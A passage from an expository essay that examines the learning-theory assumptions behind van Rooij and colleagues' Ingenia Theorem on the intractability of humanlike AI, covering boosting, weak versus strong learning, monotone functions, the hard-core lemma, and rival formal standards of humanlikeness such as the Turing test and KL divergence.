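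Two limits keep the bar from going lower. The margin over chance has to stay above Hirahara's bound, and the test has to be able to detect that margin in polynomial time. For long situations, the second limit is stricter. For example, a margin of 1/n^(log n) shrinks faster than every 1/n^d but eventually lies far above 1/2^(√n). No short program could reach that margin in the chance case, so finding one that did would show that the case was perfect. But detecting so small an advantage takes more than polynomially many pairs. Non-negligible margins are therefore the smallest that this proof can handle.

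### Scoring with sampled pairs

The test in the proof counts how often a program does something appropriate. But each pair in the data shows only what somebody did on one occasion, rather than everything that would have been appropriate. In the greetings example, a program that always says "hello" responds appropriately every time, but it matches only 30% of the recorded replies to a colleague's spoken morning greeting. To score it properly, the tester would need many records of the same situation, and a situation that takes 100 bits or more to describe may never come up twice.

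This difficulty disappears in the proof. Exactly one of the two possible behaviours is appropriate, so the recorded behaviour is the only right answer, and a program's output can be scored correctly by comparing it with the record. An engineer who applied the standard to ordinary human behaviour could not rely on this comparison. Running an unreliable method many times and keeping the best program also requires a way to score the programs. Agreement with the recorded replies is a possible substitute, but it is a different standard because it favours the most common reply.

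Having only one right answer also means that far fewer assignments of answers pass than the required score suggests. Suppose that all 100-bit situations are equally common, and that a coin toss fixes the answer to each one. The resulting score almost always differs from 50% by less than one part in 10¹⁴. A bar of 50.000001%, a margin of 1/n⁴ at this length, therefore excludes practically every possible assignment. With a million behaviours, by contrast, even the silent program passes.

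With the rule about hidden positions, for example, a program that has just one position wrong agrees with the rule in exactly half of all situations, so getting the rule nearly right is no better than guessing. Ingenia can still find that rule by algebra, so a narrow target alone does not make a problem hard. Hirahara's construction also hides its rule so well that no such shortcut exists unless every problem in NP has a fast method.

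### What a real engineer has and Ingenia lacks

Listing ways in which the formal problem is easier than the real one does not establish the premise that it is in no respect harder. To establish that, someone would have to show how to turn a fast method for the real task into a fast method for the formal one. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to turn a fast method for AI-by-Learning into one for Perfect-vs-Chance, but not how to turn a fast method for the engineer's actual work into one for AI-by-Learning. The premise could fail in at least three places.

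Condition (c) allows Ingenia any method, but the formal problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, supplies only a size cap and random examples. A real engineer can also invent a situation, put it to a person and record the response. The proof does not cover methods that depend on this. Asking can make learning much easier. Dana Angluin (1987) showed in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* that a method that may ask what a finite-state machine does with inputs of its choice, and may have its guesses corrected, can learn any such machine in polynomial time. If common cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast method can do so from random examples alone. Finite-state machines are among the simplest programs that van Rooij and colleagues consider.

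A real engineer can also be generous with memory. Ingenia may buy more, but the theorem concerns methods that succeed for every size cap under which a suitable program exists, including the tightest. The low bar on accuracy therefore comes with a strict limit on length, whereas an engineer might be happy with a program a thousand times longer than necessary. Hirahara's own theorem allows some slack between the two lengths it compares, but not enough to cover every practical length. He observes that a mild improvement to the theorem would show that if some NP problems are hard in the worst case, some are also hard on average, which is a long-standing open question.

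A stronger assumption would remove both worries. A *pseudorandom function* is a quickly computable function whose outputs no fast procedure can tell from coin tosses, even if the procedure chooses the inputs. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) credits Leslie Valiant's 1984 work with the observation that, by definition, no polynomial-time method can learn such a function. This holds for programs of any practicable length and for methods that ask questions. It also holds for the low bar, since a program that predicted the outputs non-negligibly better than chance could be used to tell them from coin tosses. But the argument assumes that secure cryptography exists, which is a stronger assumption than the one behind Hirahara's result. Basing the hardness of learning on weaker assumptions has been a major aim of the field since it began.

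The third is that a real engineer has to learn from only one kind of source, human behaviour, whereas the formal problem requires success with every source. Using a pseudorandom function as the source does not remove this difference, because nobody has shown that such a function resembles human behaviour. Guerzhoy rejects the claim of a lower bound on this ground.

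## How much the concession gives away: weak and strong learning

Computer scientists studied the better-than-chance standard long before van Rooij and colleagues adopted it. A *weak learner* is a method that does slightly better than guessing, and a *strong learner* is one that can be made as accurate as anyone likes. When a method has to work for every possible source of examples, weak learners are as hard to find as strong ones. This makes the concession to engineers smaller than it looks, although the result has limits, one of which directly concerns human behaviour.

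### Where weak learning comes from

The field's usual model of learning goes back to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984 and deals with yes-or-no questions. Schapire (1991), in *The Design and Analysis of Efficient Learning Algorithms*, illustrates it with fruit. Somebody shows the learner pieces of fruit, says which are red, and then asks about new pieces. The fruit may come in any mixture, but the test draws on the same one. If every piece is green, the learner never finds out what red fruit looks like, but this does no harm because the test will contain only green fruit too. A strong learner must succeed with every mixture, which is why computer scientists call the model *distribution-free*. The learner must also reach any accuracy short of 100% and any reliability short of certainty that the user asks for, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in how strict those demands are.

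In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Valiant proposed a much weaker requirement. Their weak learner only has to beat 50% by at least one divided by some polynomial in the size of the problem. When there are two behaviours and one is right in each situation, this is essentially the margin that van Rooij and colleagues require. Kearns and Valiant left open whether everything weakly learnable is also strongly learnable.

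There was reason to doubt that weak learners could be turned into strong ones. As Schapire remarks, 65% is a passing grade in most American schools, and one would expect 51% to be far easier to reach than 99.9%. Kearns had also argued that running a weak learner many times and letting the resulting programs vote does not work. The learner might return the same program every time, and a vote among a thousand copies of a program that is right 60% of the time is still right only 60% of the time.

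Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that any class of rules that some method can learn weakly, whatever the distribution, can also be learned strongly. It follows that if no fast method learns a class of rules with 99.9% accuracy, then for some distribution no fast method does even slightly better than guessing.

### Boosting step by step

Schapire's proof gives a method for combining programs, now called *boosting*. Suppose a weak learner always returns programs that are right 60% of the time. The method runs the learner once to get program 1. It then builds a new stream of examples by tossing a coin for each: on heads, it waits for an example that program 1 gets right, and on tails, for one that it gets wrong. Running the learner on this stream gives program 2. Program 2 is right 60% of the time there, while program 1 is right only half the time, so program 2 must have learned something that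 program 1 missed. Finally, the method runs the learner on only those examples where the two programs disagree, to get program 3. The combined program gives the answer that at least two of the three programs give.

If each program errs on at most a share a of its own stream, the combined program errs on at most 3a² − 2a³ of the original examples. This is the error rate that a majority vote of three would have if their mistakes were independent. For a = 40% it is 35.2%. That improvement is small, but the whole procedure is itself a better learner, so one can apply the recipe to it again. Doing this five more times lowers the error to 28.4%, 19.7%, 10.1%, 2.8% and 0.24%. The six levels together take 3⁶, or 729, programs.

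Later methods need fewer. The best known is AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire (1999) explain in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*. In the version given in *Boosting*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, it works as follows:

1. Give every example the same weight.
2. Run the weak learner on the weighted examples, and add up the weights of those that the new program gets wrong. Call this share w.
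3. Give the program a vote worth half the natural logarithm of (1 − w)/w, so that better programs count for more.
4. Raise the weights of the examples that the program got wrong and lower the others, until each group has half the total weight.
5. Go back to step 2, as often as needed. Then let all the programs vote.

Take ten records of whether somebody accepted coffee, numbered 1 to 10, and three rounds of boosting:

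| Program | Records it gets wrong | Their share of the weight | Value of its vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 33% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 9, 10 | 37.5% | 0.26 |

Each program gets six of the ten records right, while the vote gets eight right. On record 7, for example, program 2 is wrong, but programs 1 and 3 outvote it by 0.46 to 0.35. The vote is wrong only on records 5 and 6, where two programs are wrong.

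Writers on boosting call the margin γ. If every program beats 50% by at least γ on its own weighted examples, then after T rounds the vote is wrong on at most a share exp(−2γ²T) of the original examples. This is because each round multiplies an upper limit on this share by 2√(w(1 − w)), where w is the weighted share of examples that the round's program gets wrong. That factor is 1 when w is one half, and smaller otherwise. For w = 40% it is 0.98, so the limit falls by 2% a round, and about 230 rounds bring it below 1%.

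With a margin of one point instead of ten, the same accuracy takes about 23,000 rounds, because the number of rounds is proportional to 1/γ². Raising the accuracy takes far fewer extra rounds, since at a margin of ten points every 35 additional rounds halve the upper bound on the error. With a million examples, about 700 rounds are enough to remove every error, because the bound is then below one in a million.

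These figures are for the training examples. A program that merely stored the answers would also score perfectly on those, but a vote of 230 short programs cannot store the answers to many millions of examples. If there are far more training examples than bits in the voting programs, a good score on the training examples carries over to new situations.

The better-than-chance standard also permits tiny margins. At n = 100, a margin of 1/n⁴ would require about 2 × 10¹⁶ rounds. The number of rounds is polynomial in n, so the theorem still holds, but nobody could carry out the procedure.

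### Raising the success probability

Repetition makes up for a small success probability, δ(n), much as boosting makes up for a small margin. If a method succeeds once in 10,000 runs, 46,000 runs give about a 99% chance of at least one success, because the chance that they all fail is 0.9999^46,000, or about 1%.

The engineer then has to find a good program among the 46,000. Suppose the useless ones score 50% and a good one scores 60%. The engineer can test all of them on the same 3,100 or so fresh examples, with a 1% risk that any useless program scores above 55%. If the method succeeded only once in 100 million runs, the engineer would need 460 million runs but only about 4,900 test examples. For any δ(n) of at least 1/n^d, the number of runs is polynomial in n.

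The two procedures can also be combined. Suppose the margin is ten points and δ(n) is 1/10,000. Boosting takes 230 rounds, and each must produce a good program. About 100,000 runs per round keep the chance that any round fails below 1%. In total, about 23 million runs, with tests strict enough to preserve the margin, turn a method that rarely does slightly better than guessing into one that almost always gets 99% of its training examples right.

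### What this means for the concession

Van Rooij and colleagues cite the low bar as one reason their problem is a "gross underestimation" of the difficulty that real engineers face. For yes-or-no tasks, and leaving the size cap aside, lowering the bar from 99% to 51% reduces the work by only a polynomial amount, so no intractable task becomes tractable. Even 51% is demanding because the method must succeed with every source. Some sources consist mainly of situations that other programs got wrong, so a method that beats guessing on all of them can't have blind spots.

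This partly helps the authors, because an engineer could not avoid an impossibility proof by settling for 51% accuracy while still having to succeed with every source. But it also means that the low bar concedes little by itself. Someone who accepted a distribution-free impossibility theorem for 99% accuracy would already have most of the theorem for 51%.

Boosting assumes that a perfect program exists. If the best possible program is right in 60% of situations, reweighting can raise the share of situations it gets wrong from 40% to 50%. There may then be no program that beats guessing, in which case the next round fails. AI-by-Learning includes sources like this, but the proof of the Ingenia Theorem needs only sources with a perfect program, which stays perfect however the situations are reweighted.

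### The length of the voting program

Boosting can produce a long program: if each of 230 programs is as long as the size cap K, their combined vote may be 230 times as long as the cap allows. With a cap of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, a vote at a ten-point margin would take up to 29 gigabytes, and one at a one-point margin almost 3 terabytes. An engineer could buy that much storage, but the vote could still exceed the cap. Boosting a method that meets the low bar within the cap therefore does not necessarily produce one that meets a high bar within the same cap.

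An example that Schapire discusses shows that when a learner's output must take a particular form, beating chance can be feasible even though high accuracy is not. Suppose somebody accepts an invitation if all the conditions on one list hold, or all the conditions on another. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that no fast method can learn such rules to high accuracy if its answer must also be a two-list rule, unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised solutions.

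Beating chance with a two-list rule is easy, though. If acceptances and refusals are not equally common, always giving the more common answer beats chance. Suppose they are equally common and each list has ten conditions. Whenever the person refuses, at least one condition on each list has failed. There are only 100 ways to pick one condition from each list, so for some pair, both conditions fail in at least 1% of the refusals. The rule "accept if either of these two conditions holds" is right about every acceptance and at least 1% of refusals, so it scores at least 50.5%. It is also a two-list rule, with one condition on each list, and a method can find it by trying every pair of conditions.

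A size cap restricts the learner less than a fixed form does. Hirahara places the learning of efficient programs between *proper* learning, where the answer must have the same form as the hidden rule, and *improper* learning, where any fast program will do. Boosting fits improper learning. For AI-by-Learning, the cap does not make the low bar tractable, because the reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance covers both the low and high bars. The cap only prevents inferring a result for one bar from a result for the other.

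### More than two behaviours

People can usually act in more than two ways. With more than two behaviours, a method that beats a random guess on every distribution may be impossible to boost, as *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting* (Mukherjee and Schapire, 2011) points out. *Multiclass Boosting* (Brukhim, Daniely and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with three inputs and three labels, which the greetings can illustrate.

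Suppose the only right reply to a morning greeting is "good morning", to an evening greeting "good evening", and to a wave a wave. A weak learner returns one of two programs, neither of which can tell morning from evening. Both answer a wave with a wave, but one says "good morning" to every spoken greeting and the other says "good evening". Each greeting gets the right reply from at least one program, so their scores add up to at least 100%, however common each greeting is. The better program therefore scores at least 50%, well above the blind guesser's 33%. But any vote among these programs gives both spoken greetings the same reply, so it can't score more than two thirds when the three greetings are equally common.

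Schapire's remedy was to require more than 50% accuracy, however many behaviours there are. Mukherjee and Schapire consider this too strict, because simple programs often score below 50% and can still be combined into accurate ones. In recognising handwritten digits, for example, guessing scores 10%, and a program that scores 30% may be useful. They worked out which conditions are neither too weak nor too strong. Brukhim and colleagues propose a simpler condition, in which the learner receives a short list of candidate answers for each example. If the right answer is on the list, the learner must beat a random pick from it, whatever the list's length. The learner in the greetings example fails this condition when the list contains only "good morning" and "good evening".

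A method that merely beats 1/|B| can still be used to rule out wrong behaviours. Brukhim and colleagues run it repeatedly on reweighted examples and count each resulting program's choice of behaviour as a vote. The reweighting favours examples on which the right behaviour has had few votes, so the right behaviour ends up with more than an equal share of the votes on every training example. The behaviour with the fewest votes cannot have more than an equal share, so it must be wrong and can be eliminated. They also prove that beating chance by γ on every distribution is equivalent to being able to list about 1/γ candidates that include the right one. With a million behaviours and a margin of two percentage points, the list would have about fifty entries, which excludes nearly all the behaviours but does not identify the right one.

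So the low bar is a real concession when there are many possible behaviours, provided the method never has to handle fewer. Van Rooij and colleagues let a behaviour have any fixed number of bits, and their proof uses one bit. A method that succeeds with every one-bit source can also learn longer behaviours one bit at a time, if each situation has a single right behaviour and the cap leaves a little room. For a twenty-bit behaviour, Ingenia would treat each bit as a separate yes-or-no question and boost the accuracy of each answer to 99.95%, so all twenty bits would be right in at least 99% of situations.

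### A single distribution

All these conversions change the distribution of the examples and rely on the weak learner still doing better than chance. If a method only has to work for one distribution, this step fails, and the standards for weak and strong learning can be very far apart.

The standard example, which Schapire credits to Kearns and Valiant, concerns *monotone* functions. Suppose that each of 100 bits records whether some consideration in favour of going to a party is present, and that the function's output is whether to go. The function is monotone if adding a consideration never changes a yes into a no. Suppose also that the inputs are uniform, so that each bit is 1 half the time, independently of the others. Kearns, Ming Li and Valiant (1994) showed in *Learning Boolean Formulas* that beating chance is then easy for every monotone function, because either a constant answer,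 like that of the program that always stays silent, or a copy of a single input bit does better than chance.

Suppose yes and no are equally common, and pair up the inputs that differ only in the first bit. If the answer changes within a pair, then because the function is monotone, it is yes when the bit is 1 and no when it is 0, so copying the bit is right for both inputs. Otherwise both inputs have the same answer, and copying the bit is right for exactly one. Copying the bit therefore scores 50% plus half the share of pairs in which the answer changes. The same holds for each of the 100 bits, and by a standard inequality their shares add up to at least 100%. So at least one bit changes the answer in at least 1% of its pairs, and copying it scores at least 50.5%. A method can find a good program by testing always answering yes, always answering no, and copying each of the 100 bits on fewer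 than a million examples.

A learner cannot reach high accuracy because of the inputs with exactly 50 ones, which make up 8% of the total. Adding ones to one of these inputs never produces another, so a monotone function can assign them any answers, as long as it outputs yes for inputs with more ones and no for inputs with fewer. If coin tosses determined those answers, a learner would do no better than guessing on almost all of these inputs, and its overall accuracy could not get much above 96%. A function built from coin tosses has no short program, but one built from a pseudorandom function does, and fast methods will still fail to reach high accuracy on it if secure cryptography exists.

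Avrim Blum, Carl Burch and John Langford (1998) found a far lower ceiling in *On Learning Monotone Boolean Functions*. They proved that a simple method can always beat 50% by an amount proportional to 1/√n, but that no method with a polynomial number of examples can guarantee an advantage that shrinks more slowly than (log n)/√n. The best guaranteed score therefore falls towards 50% as n increases, though the margin stays non-negligible. Under uniform inputs, the better-than-chance standard is easy to meet for every monotone function, but no method with a polynomial number of examples can guarantee even 60% once n is large.

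Boosting cannot close this gap, because after the first rounds it would put more and more weight on inputs with about 50 ones. Copying one bit of the input beats chance on uniformly random inputs, but is not guaranteed to on these.

Both weak and strong learning can also be easy under a fixed distribution. A *read-once* formula uses each of its variables only once. Schapire's example is a car's warning buzzer, which sounds when the door is open with the key in the ignition, or when the motor is running and the driver has no seat belt on. Kearns and Valiant proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can learn such formulas even weakly for every distribution. But Sally Goldman, Kearns and Schapire found fast methods that learn them to any accuracy when the variables are independent. A distribution-free proof of hardness therefore doesn't show whether a particular distribution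 makes only weak learning easy, as with monotone functions, makes both easy, as with read-once formulas, or leaves even weak learning hard.

### The hard-core lemma

Even for a fixed distribution, failure to meet a high standard implies a limited form of failure to meet a low one. Schapire noted that if no small circuit computes a function, there is some distribution on its inputs for which no small circuit even roughly approximates it. Russell Impagliazzo proved a sharper version, now known as the *hard-core lemma*, in *Hard-Core Distributions for Somewhat Hard Problems* (1995). Suppose every program up to a certain size gets at least 1% of inputs wrong. Then, on some set of at least about 1% of the inputs, no program of a somewhat smaller size does much better than guessing.

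Boosting explains why such a set should exist. If there were none, then however the inputs were weighted, some smaller program would beat chance. Boosting could combine these programs into a vote that got fewer than 1% of inputs wrong, contradicting the supposition that no program of the original size can do so. The vote must fit within the original size limit, so the smaller programs must be smaller by a factor of at least the number of voters. For a margin γ of one percentage point, the AdaBoost bound puts that number at about 23,000, so "somewhat smaller" understates the difference. The factor is polynomial in 1/γ, which is what matters in complexity theory.

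In the monotone example, the inputs with exactly 50 ones act as the hard core. Programs do no better than guessing on these inputs but do well on the other 92%. So the lemma does not imply that a program that cannot reach 99% will do badly on ordinary inputs. It may score 96% overall, with its errors concentrated in the hard core.

### Which setting human behaviour falls under

The human behaviour distribution is one distribution, or at most a family of related ones for different people and groups. Guerzhoy points out that both the situations people meet and what they do in them have structure. Photographs, for example, have the regularities of natural images. Human behaviour should therefore be treated as a fixed distribution, for which weak learning can be possible even when strong learning is not. Whether the Ingenia Theorem covers human behaviour at all is disputed.

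A humanlike program arguably has to cope with more than one mixture of situations, since people behave like people in hospitals and courtrooms as well as at home. But boosting needs much more than a few such changes of setting. The learning method must keep beating chance as the weight shifts to whatever situations the earlier programs got wrong. A method that returns the most common response, such as silence, would eventually stop beating chance. Each round would lower the weight of the situations that suit the last response it returned, until no single response suited noticeably more situations than the others.

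Engineers can measure directly how far a given method gets. Brukhim and colleagues point out that boosting needs success only on reweighted versions of the examples at hand, not a guarantee for every conceivable distribution. An engineer could run the method round after round on records of people's yes-or-no decisions and note the margin each time. If the margin stayed above ten points for 230 rounds, the vote would match 99% of the recorded decisions. If it sank towards zero, the records with the most weight at that stage would be the decisions that the method could not learn to imitate.

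## Whether the standard can stand in for "sufficiently humanlike"

A program may meet the better-than-chance standard without being humanlike, even if it matches 99% of a person's recorded decisions, and a humanlike program may fail the standard by matching hardly any of them. How much this matters to the Ingenia Theorem depends on whether meeting the standard is meant to be sufficient for being humanlike or only necessary.

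### Enough to be humanlike, or the least required

A person must be able to read to be a good lawyer, so a village where nobody could learn to read would produce no good lawyers. This is true even though being able to read isn't enough to make someone a good lawyer.

Van Rooij and colleagues can use their standard in the same way, because their argument depends only on the claim that a program must pass to be sufficiently humanlike. Programs that pass without being humanlike, such as the one that always stays silent, do not weaken the argument.

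Some of their wording fits that claim, as when they write that the learned program "need not have high degrees of human-likeness". But the caption to their picture of Ingenia's task gives the goal as a program that "behaves (approximately) human-like", and explains this as being non-negligibly better than chance at picking possible behaviours. Readers could easily take that as a definition, so that any program meeting the better-than-chance standard would count as approximately humanlike. They also write that many algorithms may differ from human cognition and still behave in a "sufficiently human-like" way, and the better-than-chance standard is the only formal definition they offer for such a phrase.

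An engineer whose program passes the standard has built an approximately humanlike AI if passing is sufficient, but if passing is only necessary, the program has met a minimum requirement and might still not be approximately humanlike.

A program that returns greetings shows why passing the better-than-chance standard can't be sufficient for being humanlike. Chance level for this task is 25%. If the program gives a suitable reply to 26 greetings in 100 and recites a telephone number in response to the other 74, it passes by one percentage point. Of the people who greet it four times, 99.5% will hear at least one telephone number.

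Raising the required accuracy helps less than one might expect. Suppose a program replies suitably to 99% of greetings and recites a telephone number in response to the rest. A colleague who greeted it on each of 250 working days would have a 92% chance of hearing a telephone number at least once. A person who did this would worry their colleagues.

### What the set of appropriate behaviours leaves out

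The formula scores each output by whether it belongs to B_s, the set of behaviours that people may display in the situation. A program can therefore score 100% and still differ from people in any way that does not affect whether its outputs belong to B_s.

One thing the standard leaves out is how often people choose each behaviour, as in the example of the program that always says "hello". Most people who work out 17 × 24 get 408, but some forget to carry and get 388. People may give either answer, so both belong to B_s. A program that gave the most common wrong answer to every arithmetic problem would score 100%, although no person makes all of those mistakes.

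The standard also does not require coherence between situations. If the examples come from a large group, "34" and "51" are both appropriate answers to "How old are you?", so a program can give one answer to one person and the other to the next, and both will count. Habits raise the same problem. If seven people in ten always greet their colleagues with "good morning" and the other three always say "hello", a program that picks between the greetings at random, in the same proportion, gives a suitable greeting every morning. But it will use the same greeting five mornings in a row only 17% of the time, whereas each of these people always does.

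A defender could include the conversation so far in the description of the situation. If the description records that the program has just claimed to be 34, then "51" is no longer appropriate. This works within one conversation but not across two that start the same way, because neither contains a record of the other.

The formula also counts all mistakes equally. Two programs that advise parents on children's medicine might each, 99 times in 100, name a dose that a pharmacist could recommend. Both score 99%, even if one program's mistakes are doses 10% too small and the other's are doses ten times too large. The usual remedy is a *loss function*, which assigns a penalty to each mistake so that programs can be compared by their average penalty. Counting inappropriate behaviours is the special case in which every mistake has the same penalty. Somebody has to set the penalties, however, and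 *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes deciding which failures are acceptable as a problem with no perfect answers.

Finally, B_s contains no information about the process that produces the behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known example of why this might matter. He imagined a machine that holds conversations of up to, say, an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length in advance. Each time somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. All its replies are sensible, but Block argued that the only intelligence they show is that of the programmers.

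Block's machine would score 100% on the better-than-chance standard if its stored conversations were ones that people might have. No real computer could hold the list, because its length grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so any realistic size cap would exclude it. But a program short enough to meet the cap can also work quite differently from a person. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate this with sorting. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, while insertion sort takes one item at a time and puts it in its place, as card players do with a hand of cards. Both methods produce the same sorted list, so nobody can tell from the list which one was used.

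"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" remarks in passing that even if AI systems did approximate human behaviour, this would not be sufficient for treating them as models of cognition. A Radboud University news item about van Rooij and Guest's work draws a comparison with tide tables, which predicted ebb and flood long before anyone knew what caused the tides.

The argument from failure still holds. A program that ran the same process as the source would display only behaviours that the source might display, and so would score 100%. A program that scores less must be running a different process. A good score, however, doesn't show that the program is running the same process as the source.

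### Predicting a person and resembling people

The claim that passing is necessary would be false if something clearly humanlike failed. Anna, for example, throws three ten-sided dice whenever somebody asks her to choose a secret number. Nobody, including Anna before she throws, has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing the result, so people fail the standard here without being any less human.

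The chance level for Anna's choice of number depends on what B_s contains. If ten bits encode a behaviour, there are 1,024 possible behaviours. The numbers from 000 to 999 account for 1,000 of them, and the other 24 can stand for things nobody does when asked for a number. If B_s contains everything Anna might say, chance level is 1,000/1,024, or 97.7%, and a program that names any of these numbers scores 100%. If B_s contains only the number she did say, chance level is about 0.1%, and no program can do noticeably better.

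The formula measures *resemblance* (how often the program does something the source might have done) when B_s has many members, and *prediction* (how often the program does exactly what the source does) when B_s has one. Van Rooij and colleagues define B_s by what humans may do, so under their definition the formula measures resemblance in the case of Anna's dice, and any person who names a number passes.

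Their definition can require predicting behavior that nobody could predict. Guerzhoy mentions a person who uses a *one-time pad*, a secret list of random bits for encrypting messages. To encrypt one bit, Anna looks up the next bit on her list and flips the message bit if the listed bit is 1. The situation consists of the message and her place on the list, and only one response to it is right. Without the list, anyone guessing her encrypted bits will be right half the time, which is chance level. Guerzhoy says it is obvious that nobody can learn to predict such output if the pad is secret and missing from the data, but he does not consider this a natural or interesting learning problem.

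The promise that a suitable program exists within the size cap rules out a true one-time pad if the list is vastly longer than the cap. But Anna could generate her list from a short secret key, using a pseudorandom function. The promise would then hold, because a short program containing the key would score 100%, while a learner without the key still couldn't beat 50%. Ben, who has his own key, encrypts messages as competently as Anna but fails the standard when Anna supplies the examples. The coffee drinkers failed to match each other because their tastes differed, but Ben could share all of Anna's tastes and still fail.

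Where people agree, a program that resembles them will also predict their answers. For example, everyone who understands the question of whether 17 is prime gives the same answer, so B_s has one member even for a large group. The claim that a humanlike program must beat chance is much safer for questions like this. In the proof of the Ingenia Theorem, however, B_s has one member only because Perfect-vs-Chance is built that way. The proof shows that some source of that kind is hard to predict, but not whether any source that reflects agreement among people is equally hard.

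### Four programs and five other standards

Researchers could have formalised "humanlike" in other ways, and we can compare these using the greetings example. Suppose people give the usual reply ("good morning", "good evening" or a wave, depending on the situation) seven times in ten and "hello" three times in ten. The table shows how four programs do.

| Program | Suitable replies | Judge's best success on one greeting | Statistical difference from people | Same reply as a person | Suitable in every situation |
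|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "hello" | 100% | 85% | 0.70 | 30% | yes |
| Always the usual reply | 100% | 65% | 0.30 | 70% | yes |
| Usual reply or "hello" at random, 7 to 3 | 100% | 50% | 0 | 58% | yes |
| Usual reply 26% of the time, otherwise a telephone number | 26% | 91% | 0.74 | 18% | no |

All four pass the better-than-chance standard with a margin of one point, but they do less well on the other measures, each of which belongs to a rival standard. A proof that meeting a very demanding standard is intractable rules out little, because an engineer can settle for less. Such a proof may still matter more than the 2024 theorem if it concerns something that people who want humanlike AI need.

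### The Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. A perfect imitation would leave the judge at 50%, so in this test chance-level accuracy by the judge is a success for the machine.

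Against the program that always says "hello", a judge who sees one reply from each side is right 85% of the time. Seven times in ten the person says "good morning", and the judge can tell which is the program. Otherwise both say "hello" and the judge has to guess. The program that always gives the usual reply, "good morning", holds the judge to 65%, which is within Turing's limit. But over five greetings the person will probably say "hello" at least once, and the judge's success rate against this program rises to 92%. Longer tests are harder to pass, which is one reason why "passing the Turing test" means little unless one knows the conditions.

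If the judge can recognise behaviour that no person would show, a program that passes must also do well on the low bar. Each unsuitable reply exposes the program, so if the judge is right at most 70% of the time, at least 60% of the program's replies must be suitable, far above the 25% expected by chance in the greetings example. A proof that no tractable method can produce a program that passes the Turing test would therefore rule out fewer programs than a proof for the low bar with the same kind of source.

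In a test where judges compare the program with people in general, Ben would pass even though he can't reproduce Anna's encrypted bits. Passing for a person is also much closer to what AGI forecasters promise than matching one source of examples.

A proof would need a mathematical description of the judge and of what people say in conversation, which is difficult to give. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they allege, such as that a task is uncomputable, intractable or unlearnable from a feasible amount of data. All its categories involve the concept of human-level language generation, which Guerzhoy calls "inherently difficult to formalize". He suggests the Turing test as one possibility, or a stricter version in which people cannot tell the system's language from human language in any context,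 even if they are experts checking its knowledge and reasoning. He adds that not all sceptics would accept this. He also thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, they will probably do so before there is a formal proof that it is human-level.

Guerzhoy makes another argument that would apply to a very general hardness result. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that speak. If producing such organisms were intractable, he argues, then either P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can be solved quickly, or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. One weakness of this argument is that intractability concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem, and evolution has dealt with only one size. The argument also does not directly apply to the 2024 theorem, because evolution did not learn to produce speakers from samples of human speech.

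### Computational indistinguishability

Cryptography has a formal relative of the Turing test in which every fast computer program acts as a judge. Two sources are *computationally indistinguishable* if no fast program answers "yes" to output from one more often than to output from the other by more than a negligible amount, where "negligible" is a technical term. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, uses this idea to define a *pseudorandom generator*, which expands a short random seed into a longer string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses.

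Of the four greeting programs, only the one that mixes its replies 7 to 3 would pass. The program that always gives the usual reply would fail, because a test that outputs "yes" for that reply would do so for 70% of people's greetings and 100% of the program's. That 30-point difference is not negligible if it persists as situations become more complex.

The better-than-chance standard handles unpredictable people better than the low bar does, but a program can still fail it while resembling its source as closely as any outsider could check. When Anna encrypts with a short key, no fast test that lacks the key can distinguish her from a program that tosses a coin for each bit, though Anna, who has the key, could tell immediately. The program scores only 50%, which is chance. So not every humanlike program beats chance, even if "humanlike" means close to this particular source.

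A proof that indistinguishability is out of reach would therefore show something that the 2024 theorem does not: fast methods can't produce a program that passes for the source, so an engineer could not reply that nobody would notice the difference. Such proofs are possible if secure digital signatures exist. Anna can sign messages with a secret key, and anybody can check the signatures with a public one. A test that uses the public key would reject nearly all answers produced by coin tosses, and a learned program could pass only by forging Anna's signature on new messages. But being unable to forge it doesn't make anyone less human, since the difficulty again comes from one person's secret rather than from anything people have in common.

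### Matching how often people do things

Two measures take into account the frequencies that B_s discards. The *statistical difference* between two distributions is half the sum, over all behaviours, of the gap between their probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no behaviour in common. For the program that always says "hello", the gap is 0.7 for both the usual reply and "hello", so the statistical difference is 0.7.

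The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) is the average, over behaviours drawn from the source, of the logarithm of the source's probability divided by the program's. For a program that tosses a fair coin to choose between the usual reply and "hello", KL is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5), or 0.12 bits. KL is infinite for the program that always says "hello", because it gives zero probability to something people do. Fortnow explains that training a neural network to predict text amounts to reducing KL for a network of a given size, so this standard is close to what engineers already pursue.

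A program that closely matches the frequencies of a source's behaviours will often also meet the better-than-chance standard. If the statistical difference between the two is at most 0.4, at least 60% of the program's outputs are behaviours the source might show. In the proof of the Ingenia Theorem, only one of two answers is right, so that program would beat chance by ten points. The 2024 theorem therefore already applies to anyone who promises to match every source that closely. Another hardness result for close matching would add less, unless it concerned more humanlike sources.

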